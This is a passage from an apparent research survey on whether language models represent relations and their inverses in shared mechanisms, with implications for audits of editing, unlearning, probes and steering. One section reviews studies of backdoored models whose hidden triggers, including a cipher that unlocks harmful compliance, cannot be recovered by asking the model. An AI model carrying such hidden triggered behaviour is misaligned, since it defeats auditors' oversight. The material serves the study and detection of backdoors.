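The parent and child relations may have failed because each parent in the Wikidata facts has 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to the parent and back to a child often ends at a sibling. To test this, Detkov and Thomson built artificial family trees in which every parent had one child and some had a second. They trained a transformer on each tree with the middle person hidden. For comparison, they took a family line with only one child per parent and added false "child" facts until "parent" and "child" failed to undo each other by the same amount as in the trees.

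| Chance of a second child | Accuracy with real second children | Accuracy with false facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 63% | 53% |
| 20% | 35% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% | 15% |

Accuracy was 99% when there were no second children and at most 3% when the chance of a second child was 75% or more. Second children lowered accuracy about as much as false facts did, although every statement about them was true. The researchers concluded that branching acts as noise on the rule that the two relations are inverses.

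### Undoing a step and transposing a relation

The results for parents and children seem to conflict. Detkov and Thomson's models failed with these relations, but Kim and colleagues' successful model inferred more than 98% of the missing fathers and mothers, even though each father in their data also has two children. The successful model may have relied on something like a transpose, and Detkov and Thomson's models on something like a matrix inverse.

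Suppose Ann has two children, Ben and Cal. In a grid like the one at the start, a 1 means that the person in the column is a child of the person in the row.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transpose moves the two 1s to Ann's column, in the rows for Ben and Cal. It correctly records that Ann is the parent of both.

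| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cal** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

But neither grid has an inverse. A step from child to parent takes both Ben and Cal to Ann, and no matrix can recover which of them it started from using Ann alone. Going from child to parent and then back to child means multiplying the second grid by the first, which gives Ben the row (0, 1, 1). This row correctly marks Ben and Cal as his parent's children, but an inverse would give (0, 1, 0), which marks only Ben.

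For strict inverse relations, the transpose of such a grid is also its inverse, so the two approaches give the same result for successor and predecessor, or for the hours on a clock face. They can differ for parents and children. A model that scores pairs of people can accept several correct children for one parent, whereas a model that maps one person's vector to another's must produce a single vector. Training the second model to return to its starting point penalises it when it goes from a child to a parent and then to a sibling, even though the sibling is also a correct answer.

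No experiment has tested this explanation, and the two studies differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues had separate relations for sons and daughters, so each of their questions had only one correct answer. Their text gave all the facts for half of the families, the shared family names narrowed the possible answers, and their successful models needed strong weight decay. Any of these could account for the difference in results. The evidence that their model relied on a transpose is also weak, because the transpose test was almost certain to succeed.

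A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same family trees. Researchers could increase the number of children per parent and test whether a model trained on complete families with strong weight decay still works when a model trained with hidden middle steps starts to fail. They could then fit both descriptions to each model's internal states. If the explanation is right, a score for pairs should predict the withheld parents in the first model, and the second should depend on two matrices that are nearly inverses of each other.

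### What is unknown about large models

Neither study shows how large pretrained models handle converses in the facts they learned from ordinary text. Kim and colleagues say it is an open question whether such models contain a similar bilinear structure, and think it unlikely that they store all knowledge in the same way. Developers often train large language models with a weight decay of around 0.1, and all the family models failed at that setting. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate and training length, but the result gives no reason to expect the structure to appear by default.

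*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the matrices researchers can extract from larger models are too coarse to reverse. For each relation, the researchers fitted a matrix that turns the subject's vector into the state from which the model produces the object, then applied it to the subjects of every other relation. They did this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The three matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic worked about equally well on one another's subjects. The matrices for the country of a capital city and the country of a food also had much in common.

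The researchers concluded that these matrices mostly extract a general property, such as gender or country, rather than encode a specific relation. Going backwards through such a matrix would lose information, because "France" might lead to Paris, a French dish or anything else associated with the country. The model would need another mechanism to find the right answer.

Christ and colleagues did not test converses or transposes, and their method would not be a good way to do so. Their matrices map the vector for a name in the input to the model's state just before it produces an answer. Multiplying the matrices for a relation and its inverse wouldn't show whether they cancel out, because the output of the first is a different kind of state from the input of the second. Christ and colleagues also looked only for linear maps from a subject to an object. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on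 families, the model that could infer the missing parents mostly lacked such maps. A large model could therefore have a bilinear structure that this method would miss.

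## Safety tests that examined both directions

Safety researchers rarely ask how a model stores a relation, but some of their experiments test a behaviour in both directions. The experiments on hidden triggers and edited facts most closely resemble tests of the reversal curse. Others compare opposites, such as a statement and its negation, rather than converses, so their results are evidence about a different question.

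### Models that cannot name their triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might reply in French whenever a prompt contains a certain rare word. In a forward query, an auditor supplies the trigger and checks whether the behaviour follows. In a reverse query, the auditor starts from the behaviour and asks for the trigger. Auditors would like to rely on reverse queries because there are too many possible triggers to try them all.

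In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed a model a response typical of its backdoor, asked it to write a prompt that could have led to that response, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Even advanced models failed after ordinary fine-tuning, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware*. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o did much better when the training data also included a reversed copy of each example, with the response first and the prompt as the answer.

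In ordinary fine-tuning of this kind, the model learns to produce the response from the prompt, so it reads the trigger but never has to write it. The reversed copies make the trigger part of the answer, so the model has to predict it. This fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that models answered no reverse queries when training never hid the source. Success after reversed training therefore doesn't show that a model can work out its trigger from forward training alone, because the reversed copies may have taught it the missing association from response to trigger.

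Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding. They asked directly for the trigger and scored the best of several guesses by its Jaccard index with the true trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning the score was 0. Reversed training raised it to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. They suggest that small models reason less well and that the backdoors in their test were more complex. They also used a harder question, so their results don't contradict those of Betley and colleagues.

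A further stage of reinforcement learning worked better. The model proposed a trigger and received a reward that depended mainly on how often that trigger produced the hidden behaviour in ten sample prompts. For five kinds of backdoor, the score for the best of five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five, the reward rose suddenly rather than gradually.

This is a useful defence but poor evidence that the models had a link from behaviour to trigger all along. Each guess went through the forward direction, which the model had already learned, and the reward then taught it the reverse answer. The method also requires the auditor to know the hidden behaviour. The coding model found many phrases besides the intended trigger that set off the behaviour, so the reverse question can have several right answers, as it can for parents and children.

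### Reporting the behaviour but not the condition

Other researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of each model they studied. Each version brought up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct. They trained an adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. Its average score for naming the hidden topics was 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma 3 4B.

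They then trained adapters to name the three digits instead. These failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so the result is what guessing would produce. If the adapters had been right even 1% of the time, the chance of no successes in 500 tries would have been

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to recover in principle. A program can easily check a password by scrambling it and comparing the result with a stored value, but the stored value doesn't reveal the password. A model's trigger detector might work in a similar way, although Goel and colleagues say this is partly speculation. The comparison between basketball and the codes is also uneven, because basketball is a familiar concept and the codes are arbitrary digits. An adapter might do better with a trigger such as "any question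 about fish".

An adapter in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a similar limitation. The researchers tested it on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. When a second program summarised its reports, the adapter identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but it never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues were not surprised, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages and the models had never had to produce them.

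Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model they audited. The adapters detected all seven hidden behaviours in the main test, including a switch to French after a special token. But they did not recover the token, and correct reports of a behaviour often included an invented condition, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. An auditor who tried a Spanish greeting would see nothing unusual and might dismiss the report, even though the behaviour was real.

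These results favour separate mechanisms, but only in the sense that learning to act on a trigger doesn't enable a model to identify the trigger. Almost all the evidence comes from models' answers, though, and a model could hold the information in a form that neither questions nor adapters bring out. An evaluator who only asked models about their triggers could wrongly conclude that a model with a backdoor had none, while seeing a model respond to its trigger might lead an evaluator to assume that the model could also report it.

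### Correcting a fact in a pretrained model

Developers can use model editing to correct a fact without retraining the whole model. They usually check that the edited model gives the new answer, that it still does so when the question is reworded, and that unrelated answers stay the same. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) added a check in the reverse direction. The current version covers nine editing methods and six models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.

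One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France, so the edited model should answer "Paris" to the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?" They asked open questions like this only for 25 relations whose reverse question has a single answer. For 20 others, such as the relation between a person and the books they have written, they asked only yes-or-no questions. They also excluded cases where the model didn't give the expected answer to the reverse question before the edit, so a failure can't simply mean that the model never knew how to answer it.

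The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the 25 relations. The first three methods change the model's weights, WISE stores edits in an added memory, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples, without changing the weights.

| Method | Forward | Forward, reworded | Reverse, open | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 92.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
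| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 89.8% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 93.5% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Qwen3 8B had similar results, scoring 0.3% on open reverse questions with ROME, 9.0% with WISE and 48.2% with IKE. In one example, an edit made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". The edited model named the song when asked about Carmichael, but still named Ed Cobb, the original answer, when asked who wrote the song.

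The edit about Paris doesn't remove the fact that London is the capital of England, so the model might reasonably still answer London to the reverse question. But if it had connected the new fact to that question, the probability of Paris should at least have risen. Xu and colleagues measured this in Llama 3 8B. With most methods, the probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell, while that of the old answer hardly changed.

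The yes-or-no scores are higher, but they are weak evidence of a reverse link because the model can again check the edited fact in its original direction. The right answer after an edit was also always "yes", so an edit that made the model more likely to say "yes" in general would have raised the score.

IKE does better because the fact is in the prompt, where models can often use it in either direction. It still fails on about half of the open reverse questions, mostly by giving the old answer. Adding examples to the prompt also helps models edited with ROME and another weight-changing method, MEMIT, but they do worse than IKE alone.

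The results strongly favour separate mechanisms for facts that an edit writes into the weights, as Guo and colleagues' results did for diffusion models. Separate mechanisms aren't inevitable, though, since edits did spread to the converse in Kim and colleagues' small family models.

AlphaEdit succeeded 98% of the time in the forward direction, and 91% of the time with new wording, but the model still almost always gave the old answer when asked in the reverse direction. An evaluator who tested only the forward direction would have wrongly concluded that the model had replaced the old fact.

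### Removing a fact

Unlearning aims to make a model forget something, such as private details about a person. If unlearning works like editing, a model might stop answering "Ben" when asked who Ann's child is, but still answer "Ann" when asked who Ben's parent is. No published study appears to have tested this by unlearning facts in one direction and then asking for them in the other.

Existing work shows that a wrong or missing answer is poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that current methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model much more widely. When unlearning works, it does so mainly by disrupting the model's attention to the keywords in a question that support the right answer. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also distinguishes knowledge a model has lost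 from knowledge it has only suppressed.

The point about keywords gives a reason to expect trouble with reverse questions. The main keyword in a question about Ann's child is "Ann", but the reverse question asks about Ben's parent, so its main keyword is "Ben". A method that disrupts the model's use of "Ann" could therefore leave its use of "Ben" intact. This is only an inference, because neither paper's main findings concern reverse questions.

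A test would need facts about people that the model can already recall in both directions, and other facts about the same people as a control. Suppose the model starts with 90% accuracy on forward, reverse and control questions, and is then made to unlearn the forward facts. The figures below are invented to illustrate possible results.

| Forward | Reverse | Other facts about the same people | Likely explanation |
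|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 88% | The method removed or blocked only the forward link |
| 5% | 10% | 88% | The two directions depend on something in common |
| 5% | 10% | 15% | The method damaged everything about these people |

Without the control, the last row would look like evidence of a shared mechanism. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses for unlearning. An evaluator who asks only forward questions can't claim that the fact is gone.

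### Probes for truth, and the word "not"

Tests of negation are relevant to audits, although they don't involve converses. Researchers have proposed using probes to detect when a model treats a statement as false, and such a probe has to work on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Early probes often did not examine both directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes transferred better to new material when researchers trained them on statements together with their opposites. One of its training sets combined "larger than" with "smaller than", which are actually converses. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on this set were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. This shows that training on both directions is useful, but not whether a probe trained only on "larger than" would work on "smaller than".

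In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024), based on two directions they found in a model's internal states. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other does so for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. Because both directions work on affirmative statements, training a probe only on those can't distinguish between them.

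Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at every layer, where Bürger and colleagues had analysed just one. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so chance is 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

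A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose that the general direction has length g, the direction that depends on "not" has length p, and the two are at right angles. An affirmative statement contributes t times the sum of the two directions, and a negated one contributes t times their difference. A probe trained on affirmative statements reads along the sum, so its output is

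t(g² + p²) for an affirmative statement and t(g² − p²) for a negated one.

The probe's output is reversed on negated statements whenever p is larger than g. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation that each direction explained, which corresponds roughly to g² for the general direction and p² for the other. At layer 7, the general direction explained about 0.10 and the other about 0.38. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction explained more. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

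For a negated statement, the second direction can be interpreted as the truth value of the statement without the "not". In the early layers, the model apparently represents whether Paris belongs with France but has not yet applied the negation. This resembles the toy model of a shared mechanism, in which both questions use one signal and a switch acts later. However, the evidence comes only from probes.

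*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offered another explanation for the early failures, that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It tested models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found strong transfer across simple logical changes such as negation and weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks. Both explanations could be right, since models may differ in how early they apply the "not". But because the study used only one layer per model, it can't separate differences between models from differences between layers.

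A layer-7 probe would have labeled "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, but an evaluator who tested it only on affirmative statements would have thought it detected falsehood almost perfectly. Pooling affirmative and negated statements would also mislead, because a probe that is always right on one half and always wrong on the other is right 50% of the time and appears to contain no information.

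### Adding and subtracting a trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To make one for sycophancy, researchers take a model's average internal state over sycophantic responses and subtract its average over responses that aren't sycophantic. Adding the vector to the model's state should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. More and less of a trait are opposites, not a relation and its inverse, but if the vector works like a slider, the effects of adding and subtracting it should mirror each other, which researchers can test.

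Subtracting a steering vector often reverses the direction of its effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined how trait vectors change a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, usually as a side effect. Vectors that raised compliance when added tended to lower it when subtracted, and vice versa, by roughly similar amounts. In some conditions, though, the two changes differed in size in larger models.

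*Steering at the Source* (2026) added and subtracted persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and found that adding a trait made the text incoherent sooner and more abruptly than subtracting one. Subtraction harmed the text mainly when it was too strong. The paper suggests that adding a trait forces the model into unusual behaviour, whereas subtracting one moves it towards neutral responses. The negative side of the vector comes from responses without the trait, so there is no reason to expect strong subtraction to produce an opposite personality.

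Adding and subtracting the same vector can also change a score by different amounts because scores have a ceiling. Suppose a model shows a trait in 90% of its answers, or odds of 9 to 1. If adding the vector multiplies the odds by 9, to 81 to 1, the rate rises to 98.8%. If subtracting it divides the odds by 9, to 1 to 1, the rate falls to 50%. The rate rises by about 9 points in one case and falls by 40 in the other, although the two changes inside the model are equal and opposite.

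*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models by adding vectors, but never subtracted them. A trait counted as "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and adding the vector raised the score by at most 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models, with average gains of 3.8 points in one and 2.4 in the other. These small gains don't show that the traits are hard to change, because the high starting scores left little room for an increase. Subtracting the same vectors could have had a much larger effect.

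*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting a concept can promote unrelated words as well as remove a trait. Suppose a concept raises the score for the word "ocean" by 2 and lowers the score for "desk" by 1. Subtracting the concept's whole contribution lowers "ocean" by 2 but raises "desk" by 1, and if the subtraction is strong enough, unrelated words like "desk" dominate the text. Part of the paper's solution is to subtract only the positive contributions, so suppression is not just amplification with its sign reversed.

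There may also be more than one way to reduce a trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. They had low cosine similarity to the purpose-made vector, so they weren't the same vector with its sign changed. The paper cautions that different directions don't prove that the mechanisms differ, because both could act on the same later components.

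*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that reliably detect a concept but steer the model in the opposite direction. States with the concept lie further along these vectors, but adding them suppresses the concept and subtracting them promotes it. An evaluator who relied on detection alone would have chosen the wrong sign for the intervention.

The evidence mildly favours a shared signal for more and less of a trait, since reversing the vector often reverses the effect. It doesn't suggest that the two effects are equally strong, so a developer who measured only how well subtracting the vector suppresses a trait could not assume that adding it would work as well or leave the text as coherent.

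In a related experiment, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested how steering a model towards one behaviour affects another, then swapped the two behaviours. Of the pairs with statistically significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

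The cosine similarity between the two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The same paper found that a vector's similarity to the direction for refusing requests did not predict how much it changed refusals. An evaluator who had tested only the first direction in Gemma would have expected the two behaviours to rise together. If they had then used that result to make the model more open about its uncertainty, they would have unexpectedly made its answers less thorough.

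## What an audit of one direction can show about the other

For triggers, edited facts and truth probes alike, some results held in one direction but not the other. An auditor who has examined a behaviour in only one direction therefore needs a reason to think the result holds in the other. The strength of that reason depends on the mechanism, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

### What carries over under each mechanism

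| Result in the direction examined | Shared mechanism | Mirrored mechanism | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a behavioural test | The common part works, but the switch may not | One representation works, but the other may not | No more than for any unrelated behaviour |
| The auditor can describe the circuit | The common components, but not the switch or any backup routes | A prediction of what the other circuit does, once the auditor knows the transformation | Nothing |
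| A removal succeeds | The removal, if it affected the common part | The removal, if the model derives the other representation from the one removed | Nothing |
| A probe works | The probe, perhaps with its sign reversed | The probe, after the auditor applies the transformation | Nothing |

Even an auditor who thinks that sharing is likely can't infer much from a passed test. Suppose the auditor gives a 60% chance to a shared mechanism, 10% to a mirrored one and 30% to separate ones. Suppose also that the counterpart would pass 95% of the time with a shared mechanism, 80% with a mirrored one and 50% with separate ones. The overall chance that it passes is

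0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 80%.

The possibility that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two directions accounts for 15 percentage points of the 20% chance of failure. Testing the other direction directly would usually take much less work than ruling out that possibility.

### Repairs spread, and so does damage

If two directions share a mechanism, a developer may be able to fix both at once. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested how far unlearning spreads from one direction to the other. They made two models forget facts from Wikidata by training only on questions in one direction, then asked about the same facts in the other. They call these inverse questions, although some have several right answers, since a director usually makes more than one film.

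The table shows how much of the correct answer remained in the models' replies. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the old answer less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how strongly it trains against that answer. NEDS, which Dahal and colleagues propose, adds training that protects related facts.

| Model and method | Trained direction | Other direction | Other facts about the same subject |
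|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 92.6% | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 36.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 0.0% | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 74.7% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 1.5% | 67.8% | 83.4% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.8% | 27.0% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 0.0% | 43.8% | 83.9% |

Gradient ascent on Mistral removed almost everything the model could answer in the trained direction and nothing in the other. An auditor who asked only the trained questions would have judged the removal successful. NPO did equally well on those questions, but it also removed more than half of what the model could answer in the other direction. Both methods started from the same model, so how far a removal spreads depends on the method as well as on how the model stores the fact.

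The spread under NPO doesn't prove a shared record either. Mistral kept its other facts about the subject, but a reverse question starts from the object. If the fact is that Paris is the capital of France, the control tests other facts about Paris, while the reverse question starts from France. A second control, with other facts about the object, would show whether NPO had damaged those too.

Damage can spread through the same links between facts as a repair. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they connect to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject area (−0.14 to −0.25), so better-connected facts tended to be less likely to survive. The paper attributes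 this to well-connected facts sharing parameters with many others, which means the training changes those parameters repeatedly. The negative correlations are weak, and with a different unlearning method the correlations stayed positive.

A mechanism shared by both directions can also cause errors in one of them. GPT-2's circuit for predicting later years runs even when the sentence calls for an earlier year, so strengthening it would probably make those answers worse.

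### How much checking reuse can save

The best argument for transfer is that an auditor who has already established what a component does has less left to check if the counterpart uses the same component. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found that GPT-2 small relies on the same four attention heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of the four from the circuit lowered performance on each kind of sequence by 28% to 79%. They argue that knowing which components tasks share makes the side effects of editing easier to predict. They also describe earlier work in which researchers improved a model's circuit for one task by adjusting heads they already understood from another.

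Similar evidence comes from two tasks that are strict inverses. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compares the circuit for writing a formula such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words with the circuit for turning the words back into a formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first circuit reproduced 91% of the model's behaviour on the second task, and the second circuit reproduced 97% on the first. Circuits for three language tasks, including subject–verb agreement, reproduced only 1% to 4% on either task.

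Comparison with other arithmetic tasks weakens this evidence for transfer between inverses. The circuit for mathematical word problems reproduced 88% of the behaviour on writing formulas in words and 71% on the reverse, although it is the inverse of neither. Much of what the two conversion circuits share may therefore be general mechanisms for handling numbers. The main scores also cover only the first token of each answer, so a circuit could do well by converting only the first number. When the researchers scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the pattern for these two tasks was broadly similar.

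The strongest objection to transfer is that two directions can share most of their components and still differ in the ones that decide the answer. The switch may fail in one direction, a different stage may read out the result, or one direction may have backup routes that the other lacks. For example, the map that was nearly complete for addition missed important heads for subtraction. Li and Subramani also object to earlier studies that interpreted overlap as a sign of a common algorithm, because every task may need the shared components. In one of those studies, two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. When Li and Subramani used two methods to extract circuits for the same task, the two circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, less than half of what one of the methods gave between circuits for different tasks.

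A defender of transfer can reply that this mainly discredits counting components. An auditor can also test what the components do by running one direction's circuit on the other task. But even a component that researchers have described may need to be re-examined. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined an attention head that an earlier study had labelled a "previous-token" head. Across 150 samples of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

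That result shows that a component's role can change with the input, so an auditor should check the role again on the counterpart's prompts. The label may still be right for the original task, since the samples came from general text. Rechecking a known component is still quicker than starting from nothing, so reuse is a good reason to look in the same places first. But the auditor still needs to test the counterpart's own switch, readout and backup routes.

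### A procedure for comparing two directions

An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Test the counterpart's behaviour, using as many prompts and wordings as in the original test.
2. Find a circuit for each direction independently, using the same method.
3. Run each circuit on the other task.
4. Ablate each circuit and measure the damage to both directions.
5. Patch internal states from one direction into the other.
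6. Repeat the comparisons with an unrelated task, and compare the overlap with chance.

An auditor has to find the circuit for each direction separately, because a search on mixed data can make two mechanisms look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with addition and a task about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means matching the full model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the specialised circuits (0.92 and 0.60). Nearly all its connections came from at least one of those circuits. An auditor who mixed questions in both directions could likewise mistake two mechanisms for one.

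The results of step 3 also need a baseline. The same paper compared 136 pairs of variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. One-way transfer between a relation and its inverse is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because it is also the usual result for two versions of one task.

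### Ten string operations

Mondorf and colleagues made these measurements on a 58-million-parameter model that edits strings. Each circuit is a set of individual neuron outputs. Two pairs of the model's ten operations resemble converses, because swapping the two input strings turns one operation into the other. Given x and y, "append" produces xy and "prepend" produces yx. "Remove first" leaves y, and "remove second" leaves x.

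The circuits for "append" and "prepend" had a Jaccard index of 0.46, the highest of any pair. They use 34% and 39% of the nodes, so the index for two random sets of those sizes would be about

(0.34 × 0.39) ÷ (0.34 + 0.39 − 0.34 × 0.39) ≈ 0.22.

The overlap is about twice what we would expect by chance. Mondorf and colleagues also divided the number of shared nodes by the size of the smaller circuit, which gave 0.61. This measure is useful when one circuit is much larger than the other, because a small circuit could lie entirely inside a large one and still have a low Jaccard index.

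They then ran each circuit on the other operations and recorded how often the output was exactly right:

| Circuit | Share of nodes | Append | Prepend | Remove first | Remove second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 34% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Prepend | 39% | 64% | 73% | 41% | 88% |
| Remove first | 28% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 55% |
| Remove second | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

In both pairs, the larger circuit could often do the smaller one's task, but never the reverse. The "prepend" circuit succeeded on "append" but did even better on "remove second", so its success on "append" is weak evidence of a link between counterparts. An auditor who hadn't also tested it on "remove second" would probably have wrongly inferred such a link.

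High overlap did not guarantee transfer either. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last characters had an overlap index of 0.42, compared with about 0.09 expected by chance. Yet the reversing circuit was right on only 1% of swaps, and the swapping circuit was right on 27% of reversals.

The result of an audit also depends on which part of the answer the auditor scores. Mondorf and colleagues scored how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched those of the full model, with 1 meaning identical. The circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 on swapping when they averaged over the whole output, but 0.01 on the first and last characters, which are the only ones that differ between copying and swapping.

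Some of these failures may have occurred because the researchers held every node outside a circuit at its average value for that circuit's original task. In the toy model of a shared mechanism, a search that used only "greater than" questions would leave the switch out of the circuit, because the switch is always at +1 on those questions. If the experimenter then runs the circuit on "less than" questions with those average values, the switch stays at +1 and every answer about two different numbers is wrong.

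*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* instead takes the values outside the circuit from another example of the new task. In the toy model, that would set the switch to −1 and make every answer right. The same shared mechanism could appear to transfer perfectly or not at all, depending on the method. An auditor should try both methods. If only the second succeeds, that would suggest that the two directions share the circuit but need a different setting somewhere outside it.

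### An audit for leaked client names

Suppose a consulting firm has a model trained on its documents and wants to release a version that doesn't reveal which client each project is for. The developer has the model unlearn these facts using questions like "Which client is Project Heron for?" All the figures in this example are invented.

The auditor asks 200 such questions. The model named the client 180 times before unlearning and never does so afterwards. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no leaks would be

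0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the auditor can claim that the model probably leaks less than 1.5% of the time on questions of this kind.

The auditor then gives the model the client's name and asks for the project. A client may have several projects, so naming any of them counts as a leak. The model leaked in 150 of 200 cases before unlearning and still leaks in 120. The release version therefore fails the audit, regardless of what a study of its circuits might find.

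The developer repeats the unlearning with both kinds of question. Neither kind then produces a leak, and the model still answers other questions about the same clients and projects. The auditor can claim that the model rarely answers either kind of question directly, but not that the link is gone. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires that the model not reveal the knowledge through other chains of reasoning or after attempts to recover it. To test this, the auditor might ask which client the manager of Project Heron works with, or retrain the model on a few of the removed facts and check whether it can then answer questions about the others.

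Circuits become useful for a different decision. The firm also keeps an internal version of the model that still contains the facts, with a probe that raises an alarm when the model looks up a client from a project. The developer wants to claim that the probe also detects when the model looks up a project from a client.

The auditor finds a circuit for each direction, and the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.40. Circuits found from two different sets of project questions have an index of 0.60. But the project circuit and a circuit for naming capital cities have an index of 0.38, so the overlap between the two directions is not evidence of a special link. Ablating the project circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points on project questions, 25 on client questions and 22 on capital cities. These results suggest that the two directions share little beyond general-purpose components.

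Next, the auditor copies a state from "Which client is Project Heron for?", whose answer is Aldous Foods, into "Which project is for Brook Bank?", whose answer is Project Lark.

| Answer after the patch | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Heron | Both questions use a common record of the project and its client |
| Aldous Foods | The state mainly carried the answer to the project question |
| Lark | The client question doesn't use this state, at least in this form |

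The model nearly always answers "Lark". A mirrored mechanism is still possible, so the auditor fits a transformation between the two kinds of state on some projects and tests it on others, where it fails. Finally, the probe detects 95% of lookups from project to client but only 8% from client to project, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, so the developer needs a second probe for that direction.

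Other results would have supported different claims:

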